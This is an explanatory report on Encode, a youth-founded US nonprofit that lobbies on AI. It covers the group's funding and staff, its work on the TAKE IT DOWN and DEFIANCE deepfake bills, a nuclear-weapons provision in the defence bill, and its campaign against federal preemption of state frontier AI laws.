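# Encode's youth-led AI safety advocacy in US federal policy

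## What is Encode, and how did a student network become a Washington lobby?

Encode is a US nonprofit that lobbies for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020 as Encode Justice, a volunteer network of students worried about biased algorithms. It now has a paid staff of ten, most of them in Washington. Much of its recent work concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as a mass-casualty attack or a system that its makers can no longer control. The laws it seeks on that subject apply mainly to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and to the companies that build them.

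### A campaign against bail algorithms

Revanur was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California, when she started the group to oppose Proposition 25, a state ballot measure. The measure would have replaced cash bail, in which defendants pay to stay free until trial, with algorithms that, as The Hindu explained, estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or skip court. Revanur objected to the estimates. The news organisation ProPublica had found severe racial bias in a similar tool in the American justice system.

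Voters rejected the measure in November 2020. TIME, which included Revanur on its 2023 list of the most influential people in AI, reports the defeat but does not credit the students for it. They were teenagers whose group was only a few months old, and they probably did not decide a statewide vote.

The group carried on with related causes. Revanur's early personal page, *About Me*, named the group's concerns as bias, discrimination and surveillance in systems "ranging from facial recognition technology to pretrial risk assessment tools". The fullest list of members' activities is in InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, published by a conservative watchdog critical of the group. Members ran weekend phone banks and backed a national ban on facial recognition in 2021. That September they joined the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union in a week of protest against the technology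 in schools. By April 2023 they had given AI ethics workshops to more than 15,000 students.

Estimates of the network's size vary by source and date. In 2023, TIME reported 800 members in 30 countries in September, InfluenceWatch reported just over 600 in October, and The Hindu reported close to 900, all in high school or college. By June 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group allied with some Encode Justice chapters, reported more than 1,000 students in over 40 US states and 30 countries (EFF, 2024). That December, Encode's lawyers claimed over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), a request to give a federal court its views on a lawsuit. These numbers probably all come from the group itself, and none of the sources explains who counted as a member. They support only a rough estimate of several hundred to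 a thousand or so young people.

The network gave its founder early access to the White House. According to The Hindu, Revanur advised the Office of Science and Technology Policy on its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a framework of unenforceable principles. In 2023 Revanur helped organise an open letter asking the office and congressional leaders to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. An invitation to a roundtable with Vice President Kamala Harris followed soon afterwards. Encode later told the court that it had "contributed to" both the blueprint and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The invitation is evidence of access, but not of whether Encode changed the wording of either document.

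### From unreliable AI to underestimated AI

Revanur described two changes of mind in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast on AI risk.

The first was about whether people would overestimate or underestimate AI. In 2020 Revanur expected society to hand more and more authority to AI, with criminal justice as the leading example. Revanur worried that AI "wouldn't be good enough" and that people would overrate it, deferring to biased or unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. Revanur now has the opposite worry, that society "is greatly underestimating and underpreparing for AI capabilities".

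Friends had tried to persuade Revanur to take the larger risks seriously, without success. Revanur's view changed through daily use of ChatGPT rather than any particular argument, after OpenAI released it in late 2022, during Revanur's first year at college. Revanur attributes the earlier view to being a "capabilities sceptic" who had not extrapolated far enough when picturing the future, and who needed to get used to a degree of extrapolation that felt uncomfortable at first.

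That account is a recollection, told to an audience that largely shares the later view, and Encode's public positions changed more slowly than it suggests. In September 2023, Revanur was still talking to TIME about the harms of social media and the decades lawmakers had taken to act on them. At the end of 2024, Encode told the court that it worked on "the issues of today", including deepfakes and children's safety online, and on preparing for "the possibility of transformative AI". By 2026, the order of its concerns had changed. On its home page, Encode warns that AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty", and escape human control altogether, but it doesn't list algorithmic bias, the reason the group was founded.

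Both fears start from people handing over authority to machines, but they call for different laws. A legislature can stop judges from using an unreliable risk score. But if a model is more capable than anyone in government expects, a rule about courtrooms does little, and the law has to regulate the company that trains the model. Much of Encode's later programme follows from this.

### From volunteers to lobbyists

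The second change was in method. The student network could produce a burst of activity in a chosen state, or a lot of calls to members of Congress. But Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it could seldom turn the efforts of "uncompensated high school and college-age volunteers" into political results, and that the costs outweighed the benefits. This is a judgement from experience, and it is hard to check because Revanur gave no figures for either.

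Encode looks for organisations that already hold a position, such as child-safety groups, and helps them speak for themselves. Its coalition against federal limits on state AI laws works this way. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that public anger about AI makes this the moment for a grassroots movement. Revanur answered that people's views on AI are too varied, and often too unformed, for anyone to claim to be "the voice of the people".

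Encode also had to compete with industry lobbyists, some of whom had spent ten or fifteen years building relationships. Revanur complained of making a careful case to legislators and still getting "clobbered by industry". A paid lobbyist who stays in Washington has a better chance of matching those relationships than students who graduate and move on. Encode's advertisement for a Director of Federal Affairs shows how much the group has changed. It offers $175,000 to $210,000 a year to someone with "deep DC relationships" who can draft and negotiate bill text. Knowledge of AI policy is preferred but not required.

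### Name, legal form and staff

Encode Justice became Encode in the second half of 2024. EFF still used the longer name in June. By the autumn Encode was using the short name in its press releases, although a December release on deepfakes still ended with a paragraph headed "About Encode Justice". The December court papers use only "Encode".

Encode's legal form changed at about the same time. Encode Justice had been a project of Future Incubator, a programme that offers youth groups fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and manages money for a project that is not a legal entity. Future Incubator belonged partly to the left-wing advocacy group March On, and as late as 2024 a grant for Encode Justice went to the March On Foundation. From 2025 money went directly to a new body, Encode AI Corporation. congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, an unofficial digest of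 lobbying records, classes it as a 501(c)(4), the tax category for "social welfare" organisations. Such organisations may lobby without the limits that apply to charities, but donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from tax.

Federal law requires organisations to report lobbying above a certain level. Encode (2025) reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses for the second quarter of 2025 and named two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen. They lobbied on the annual defence bill, the blocking of state AI laws, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against sexual images published without consent. Encode has since hired outside firms as well. One of them, theGROUP DC, accounts for $90,000 over three filings, according to congress.wiki.

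Encode stayed very small until recently. *Small Nonprofit Accuses OpenAI of Intimidation Tactics Over AI Safety Law* (fundsforNGOs, October 2025) described it as a three-person nonprofit. Its 2026 staff page lists ten people. Seven work in Washington, including Gandhi and Billen, who are now co-executive directors. Revanur, the president, is in San Francisco, and the other two are in Sacramento and Boston.

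Several of Encode's staff came from the institutions it tries to influence. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, once worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Seve Christian spent seven years in California's legislature and was the lead staffer on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which Encode co-sponsored. Calvin and McGrail both also worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another group that lobbies on catastrophic risk.

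### Who pays

Encode's early funders were mostly foundations interested in young people, technology and racial justice. The Hindu named the Omidyar Network, the We Are Family Foundation, America's Promise Alliance and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations. Some of these still fund Encode, but the large grants with published amounts come from people worried about advanced AI.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through a process in which outside evaluators recommend grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $50,000 for Encode Justice, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $516,000. Of the three panels of evaluators in 2025, the "Freedom Track" recommended $504,000, the main panel $12,000, and the "Fairness Track" nothing. The fund warns that not every recommendation becomes a grant.

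In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, added $250,000 in general support. Its *Encode* (2025) gives the amount, and its *2024 Grants* gives the year. These were large sums for an organisation of three people, and they help explain how it could hire.

Encode's *Donate* page also lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund as funders. The group refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from ordinary employees of those companies and says it has received some from employees at every one. The published rule doesn't mention investors. Encode's funding later became contested when OpenAI's lawyers began asking about it.

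### Is Encode still youth-led?

At the end of 2024, Encode described itself differently to different audiences. In court papers of 27 December, it called itself "youth-led" and argued that it could speak for the public interest because it represented "a movement of young people", the generation that would live with OpenAI's technology. Encode (2024) used "youth-led" again in a press release two days later. But when Encode announced a new law on AI in nuclear weapons systems that same month, it introduced itself as "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security", without mentioning young people.

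The home page now mentions "a small advocacy team" and gives no membership figure. Encode's president is still its young founder, Revanur, who was 18 in September 2023 and so is in her early twenties. But several of the policy staff are mid-career lawyers or former officials, and professionals run the federal work. "Youth-led" is still a fair description of Encode's origins and its president. It was always weak as a claim to represent a generation, because there is no sign that the members elected anyone or voted on positions, and it is weaker now that Encode largely leaves the volunteers out of its account of itself. Revanur's refusal to be "the voice of the people" fits the present organisation better than the language of the 2024 brief does.

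### State laws, federal laws and bills that must pass

Two features of American lawmaking explain most of what Encode does in Washington. The first is that states and Congress can both make laws on the same subject. When those laws conflict, the Constitution gives priority to federal law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if it sets no federal rules to replace theirs. Lawyers call this preemption. In the AI debate, a moratorium is preemption for a set number of years, during which states may not enact or enforce their own AI laws.

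Encode has a lot to lose here because its main successes on frontier AI are state laws. Its list of wins includes laws in California, New York and Illinois that, between them, require frontier companies to disclose their safety measures, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Revanur also values these laws as leverage, and told 80,000 Hours that groups opposing preemption will not agree to a federal law unless it is stronger than what the states already have.

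The second feature is that most bills in Congress die without a vote, while a few almost always pass. The best known of these is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Members attach many other measures to it, which then become law with it. A small lobby needs floor time and a majority in both chambers to pass its own bill, but getting a paragraph into the NDAA can mean persuading a few members and their staff on the armed services committees, then making sure that nobody important objects enough to take it out. The job advertisement for a director of federal affairs lists the NDAA and appropriations bills, which fund the government, as vehicles for Encode's priorities.

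Opponents can use the same route. In the spring of 2025, Gandhi and Billen were lobbying for provisions in the next defence bill. They were also working on H.R. 1, President Trump's large tax and spending bill, because its supporters had included a provision to preempt state AI laws.

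## What has Encode asked of the federal government, and what became law?

In May 2024, a year before Gandhi and Billen lobbied on the defence bill, they helped Revanur and other colleagues at Encode, then called Encode Justice, write *AI 2030*. *AI 2030* set out 22 demands for governments and companies to meet by 2030. It covered sexual deepfakes, which are now subject to criminal penalties under a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. Encode also claims credit for a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons, and for a passage about defence research in a Senate committee report.

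### The AI 2030 agenda

Revanur was 19, and the other four authors, Gandhi, Billen, Luke Drago and Lysander Mawby, were 22. They released the agenda on 16 May, a few days before governments met in Seoul for an AI summit. Revanur told The Washington Post, in an article Encode has republished, that "we want young people and their concerns to be on the agenda".

More than 300 people signed the list of 22 demands within about a day, according to *AI 2030*, a forum post announcing the launch. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the civil rights leader Maya Wiley. Their support probably helped the group, whose members had faced "age bias", as Revanur put it in the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*. But signing the whole list is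 weak evidence that someone supports any particular demand.

| Heading in *AI 2030* | Demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust and human connection | 9 | Governments should require disclosure of AI-generated political advertising. Companies should label AI output and limit the spread of deepfakes. |
| Protect our fundamental rights and freedoms | 4 | Governments should require public impact assessments and independent audits of AI systems that affect people's rights. |
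| Secure our economic future | 3 | Governments should form a global retraining fund and be willing to consider a universal basic income. |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons | 2 | Governments should ratify a treaty against offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control. |
| Cooperate for a safer today and tomorrow | 4 | Governments should create a global authority on AI. Each should also require evaluations of the most advanced systems and make negligent developers liable. |

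Fourteen of the demands are for governments, five are for companies, and three are for both. Only the call for national rules on advanced models names the United States, along with China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The federal government could act alone on several others, such as those on political advertising, impact assessments and research on bias. The weapons ban explicitly needs a treaty, and the global authority, a proposed international research institute and the retraining fund would also need agreements between governments.

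In an interview that Encode has republished, Revanur described the agenda as "a to-do list for us" and expected the global authority to take years. Billen thought labels on AI output and disclosure in political advertising were closer to happening, because President Biden's executive order already had language on watermarks and Senator Amy Klobuchar had an election bill. Encode's first big federal success instead came on sexual deepfakes, where the agenda had asked companies to act but had not asked Congress to create a new crime.

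### The campaign against sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. In the *Coalition Letter DEFIANCE and TAKE IT DOWN* (2024), Encode and its allies told House leaders that sexual deepfakes had become easy to make. A few years earlier, a perpetrator had needed hundreds of pictures of the target and considerable technical skill, but now anyone could upload one clothed photograph to a free website and get a fake nude in seconds. Students were doing this to one another, in cases from Beverly Hills, California, to Aledo, Texas. Victims experienced anxiety and isolation, and feared that the pictures might reappear at any time. Some left the internet or changed their names.

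The coalition's numbers are less reliable than its description. It cited a 2023 magazine article for its claims that 98 per cent of deepfakes online were explicit and that 99 per cent of the people in them were women. For schools, it used a Center for Democracy & Technology poll in which 15 per cent of children knew of other children at their school who had made or been the victim of such an image in the past year. A whole school can hear about one case, so the share of children who are victims could be far smaller.

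Encode ran the campaign with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another group that lobbies on AI policy. They launched a petition on 4 December 2024 and published the letter the next day. Axios (2024) confirmed that the two groups had organised it and counted 27 signatories, while Encode (2024) claimed "over 30". The published letter lists 34. The signatories range from the conservative American Principles Project to the consumer group Public Citizen, and include a software trade association and RAINN, the national organisation against sexual violence.

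The coalition wanted the House to pass two bills that the Senate had already approved. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would make publishing the images a crime and require platforms to remove them. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people responsible. The House passed neither before that Congress ended, so both had to be reintroduced.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, reintroduced TAKE IT DOWN in January 2025. The Senate passed it without objection on 13 February. Encode then signed another coalition letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published. Encode's two lobbyists also worked on the bill in the quarter when the House voted. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, according to Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

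Encode says it "helped pass" the law, which is fair, but many others helped too. The office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, the bill's House sponsor, credits her and the leadership of First Lady Melania Trump. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which also signed the 2024 letter, says in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the White House invited its staff to the signing in recognition of their role. The bill would probably have passed in 2025 without Encode, since the First Lady supported it and only two House members voted against it. Encode's campaign contributed more clearly in late 2024, when it brought a wide range of groups together behind the bill before the First Lady took it up.

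### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

The criminal part of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. It is a crime to knowingly publish either kind online if certain conditions hold. For a real image of an adult, the publisher must have known, or had reason to know, that the person expected privacy. For a forgery, the person must not have consented to its publication. In both cases prosecutors must also show three further things:

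- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

For an image of someone under 18, prosecutors must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime under the Act, but making a fake and keeping it private is not.

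The second part of the Act lets victims get images removed without going to court. A victim, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed written request. The request must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, give contact details, and include a short statement that the victim believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.

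These duties apply to public websites and apps that mainly host content from their users, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces them, including against nonprofit platforms, which it usually cannot regulate. FTC (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

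### Enforcement since 2025

The Act's criminal provisions took effect when Trump signed it, but platforms had a year to prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Federal prosecutors in Ohio won the first conviction in April 2026. The defendant, Strahler, had sent messages containing AI-generated harassment to at least six women, Court Watch reported. By July, prosecutors had won three cases involving manipulated images, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarised Court Watch's findings. The Justice Department has also made its first seizure under the Act, taking web domains that published fake nudes of famous women. The seizure required a judge to find probable cause of a crime, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

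All three prosecutions involved people who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against "more isolated and targeted" abuse, such as a single fake made by a former boyfriend or a classmate. This is a serious limit for Encode, because it and its allies mostly described cases of this kind to Congress. A student whose classmate posts one picture may get more help from the removal process than from a federal prosecutor.

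Platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026. The week before, the FTC had sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On 20 May it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC told each site to comply at once but said its letter was not "a formal determination" of a violation. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to its complaints website if a platform has not acted within 48 hours. None of these steps is a fine, so they don't show how strictly the FTC will apply the deadline.

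### The danger of wrongful takedowns

Before the House voted, civil liberties groups objected to the bill's removal process. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on internet law scholar Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Congress for passing the bill without amendment despite serious concerns about free speech and due process.

A platform has 48 hours to act on a removal request, and the safe choice is usually to delete the image. It risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from being sued for removing a lawful image in good faith, provided that the facts made unlawful publication apparent. The person who posted the image has no right under the Act to contest the request, so someone could use a false claim to suppress lawful material, such as a news photograph.

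Copyright law has had a similar system for years, and people abuse it. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false copyright claim that briefly removed an article about a search-marketing firm. Under copyright law, the publisher can file a counter-notice asking for the material back, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such step.

Supporters answered that the images have little claim to constitutional protection. In its *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the Supreme Court already lets Congress restrict obscenity, child sexual abuse material and speech integral to a crime, and that the bill is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is a good defence of the criminal provisions, which have exceptions for matters of public concern and for images shared in good faith with police, courts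 or doctors. It is a weaker defence of the removal provisions, where the concern is that legal images will be taken down.

A counter-notice would have met part of the objection, but it would also have let abusers fight a removal while the victim waited. *AI 2030* had itself asked for rules on AI-generated content to be "narrowly scoped to avoid infringing on protected expression". The criminal offence comes closer to that standard than the removal process does.

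### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a right to sue, which TAKE IT DOWN does not. They would have ten years to claim up to $250,000 from anyone who made, distributed or solicited a sexual deepfake of them, or who possessed one intending to distribute it. Platforms would not be liable, as the Riverfront Times explained. Encode organised a separate open letter supporting the bill, but the Sexual Violence Prevention Association has the stronger claim to authorship, since it says it worked with victims and Congress on the draft.

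In May 2025, advocates thought that the bill was on a "gliding path", Axios (2025) reported. The Senate passed it again without objection on 13 January 2026 (Hoodline, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". Later that month its House sponsors, the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Republican Laurel Lee, held a press conference with Paris Hilton to demand a vote, according to Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates*, 2026). By July the bill was still stuck in the House, and Ocasio-Cortez blamed the Judiciary Committee. The Senate has passed the bill, which Encode has backed, in two successive Congresses, but the House has not passed it in either.

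### AI and nuclear weapons

Encode's other federal law is Section 1638 of the defence bill (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, a short passage about AI in nuclear forces that became law in December 2024. The text, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion. In it, Congress lists some benefits of AI, such as better modelling of weapons for maintaining the stockpile, and urges "particular care" to avoid AI exposing the country's most critical strategic assets to compromise.

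Under the statement of policy that follows, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The three safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons systems, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The section does not ban any particular system, require tests or set a penalty. Under it, the military can still use AI in early warning, where a false alarm could mislead the people making the decision. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* that the AI provisions in the whole bill "do not substantially regulate the use of AI".

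Encode describes the section in stronger terms than the statute uses, saying on its home page that AI "must never" compromise nuclear safeguards and that a launch "must always" require positive human action by the president. The statute uses "should not", and the human actions it mentions are those that carry out the president's decision. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* also overstated the section, describing it as a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The section is more useful as a principle that members of Congress can cite when writing a binding rule.

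In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says it "helped develop key aspects of the provision", worked with the offices of both armed services committees and led a coalition. On its home page, Encode goes further and calls it "our provision". The claim is plausible for so short a passage in a defence bill, but it relies on Encode's own account, without the press confirmation that exists for the deepfake letter.

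### Research at DARPA

Encode's most recent federal win of this kind is smaller. The group says it "secured report language" with the Senate's defence spending bill for fiscal year 2026. The language directs DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to put research on AI reliability, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and hardware security ahead of deploying AI in defence systems. Report language is a committee's written explanation of a bill. It is not law, but agencies have reason to follow it because the same committee decides their budgets. Encode's claim is hard to trace because the link beside it on the group's home page is labelled "NDAA FY2026", which is a different bill.

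### What remains of AI 2030 in Washington

Federal law matches the agenda most closely on deepfakes, but only in part. *AI 2030* called for companies to find and limit harmful deepfakes themselves, including libellous ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, and platforms don't have to remove one until a victim asks.

Billen's two hopeful cases have gone less well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which included language on watermarks, and told agencies to review what they had done under it, according to the order's text at CounselStack. In September 2025, Biometric Update reported that neither of two main bills on AI in political advertising had become law. The Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act, a newer counterpart to the demand for labels, would have the federal standards agency work on synthetic content. A House committee approved it 35 to 0 in June 2026,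 according to Rep. Foushee's office (2026).

The same committee advanced measures to improve the government's capacity to test frontier AI and to measure data centres' energy and water use, which both overlap with the agenda's last heading. A bill from Rep. Lieu's office would strengthen federal AI standards and testing and fund AI education. These bills would build the government's own expertise, but *AI 2030* also asked for compulsory evaluations of the most advanced systems and liability for negligent developers.

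*AI 2030* called for a treaty covering all fully autonomous offensive weapons, while section 1638 states a principle about nuclear command. No federal law corresponds to *AI 2030*'s demands for mandatory audits of biased systems, a global retraining fund and a global AI authority. The binding rules for frontier companies that come closest to its proposals are the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

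## How has Encode fought federal attempts to block state AI laws?

Since the spring of 2025, Congress and the White House have made three main attempts to override state AI laws. Encode has helped organise the opposition each time, and none has become a statute.

### The laws Encode wants to keep

Encode's main stake is in three state laws on frontier AI, the first of which was California's. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections in a report. Those ideas became the core of SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

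Co-sponsors of a California bill can take part in negotiating it. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode used its position as a co-sponsor of SB 53 to keep the bill's coverage of models that companies use only internally, despite industry pressure. Encode failed to keep a requirement for outside audits.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report critical incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 adds the audits that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker had signed the Illinois bill by early August 2026, according to *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026). Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, another group that lobbies for safety laws.

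### The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. Members were voting on the whole bill, so the close vote is weak evidence of how much support the ban had.

The Senate considered the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal money, so the ban's supporters tied it to broadband grants. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) described a version under which states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme.

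The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions fit the budget rules, then required clarification that the condition applied only to $500 million in new grants. Encode (2025) argued that the revised text was still a trap because a state that took any of the new money would also put at risk its full share of the existing $42.5 billion.

Encode published that analysis on 28 June with a letter from more than 140 advocacy organisations, many of them concerned with children. It had led the effort with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The signatories objected that the ban would wipe out state laws, including those on sexualised AI companions and whistleblower protection, "without putting new federal protections in place". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the letter the same day.

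Two state legislators, a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, led a separate letter from 260 lawmakers, with signatories in every state. Encode welcomed the letter but did not claim to have organised it.

Supporters cut the ban to five years, and Blackburn briefly agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz before abandoning it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* also reports. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, since Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once it was going to fail. Blackburn's use of the letter is good evidence that Encode's coalition reached an important senator, but weaker evidence that the letter decided the outcome, because she was ready to compromise after sharing it.

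### The defence bill and the executive order

By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) as a new way to block state AI laws, as the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, led a late push to include one in the bill.

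House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was trying to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill while negotiators settled the final version. No one published the text of the measure, so its length and scope were unknown. *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, which MacKenzie wrote for ARI, Encode's ally in the deepfake campaign, pointed out that the House and Senate had already passed their own versions of the bill without preemption.

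Conservatives were prominent among the opponents. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, named Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among them, and quoted Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene's demand that "federalism must be preserved". More than 200 state legislators also wrote to Congress. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said leaders were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

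Revanur credits the whole coalition with holding off preemption. Encode's share is harder to judge here than in the budget fight, where its letter and Blackburn's response are both public. Republican governors had their own reasons to defend state power and could reach Republican leaders without Encode's help.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

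Encode's coalition can stop a bill in Congress, but that does not protect state laws from lawsuits or keep states from weakening them under pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices.

### From a ban to a federal framework

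In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered substantial federal rules in exchange for preemption. Frontier companies would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would receive $100 million a year and the power to write rules for auditors.

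In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a lawyer who studies catastrophic risk, explained why this could reach far beyond the three frontier laws. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release. Courts would probably consider a state law's practical effect as well as its name. The Supreme Court previously struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

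On that reasoning, the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override state rules for children's chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

State lawmakers opposed the three-year ban in a 16 June letter to Congress, published by ARI (2026). Two days later, a group of organisations asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. In their letter, published by Demand Progress (2026), they acknowledged that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" but argued that Congress could pass those on their own merits.

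Encode does not seem to have issued a public statement on the draft. The best guide to its view is Revanur's interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded the day after the Illinois legislature passed the audit bill and apparently shortly before the draft came out. Revanur said that Encode did not want "the easy way out of just codifying what we already have in California" and that it wanted a federal law that improved even on the Illinois bill and gave CAISI enough resources. The draft partly met these goals by funding CAISI and setting up stronger audits, but its wide preemption clause probably made it unacceptable to Encode.

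On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors, laws that apply to everyone, and rules for those who deploy or use AI.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the revisions but found new problems. States would lose their powers immediately, while the federal audit market would take years to build. The bill also dropped the three-year limit, so preemption would be permanent. It gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, although whistleblower protection is a central part of SB 53.

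### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption point to the cost of complying with many different state laws. Trump said no company could seek "50 Approvals every time they want to do something", StateScoop reported. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle fifty sets of rules more easily than start-ups can. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, S&P Global (2025) reported. The estimate comes from an interested party and covers only government savings, so it does not address the coalition's worry about harm to the public.

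Knapp replied that the feared patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because California, New York and Illinois have built on one another's work and are creating something close to a national standard. Knapp's argument is right about the frontier laws. Bullock, who does not want to defend broad preemption, also found their transparency requirements substantially identical. But the argument is less convincing about AI laws in general, since Texas, Colorado and Idaho have each regulated different things in different ways.

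Another argument for blocking state AI laws is constitutional. AI models are developed in a few places and sold everywhere, so a strict California law can in effect set the rules for people who have no vote there. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier drew on the Federalist Papers, the founders' essays defending the Constitution, in testimony to a House Judiciary hearing. He argued that the threats AI poses to national security and economic stability make frontier models a matter for the federal government.

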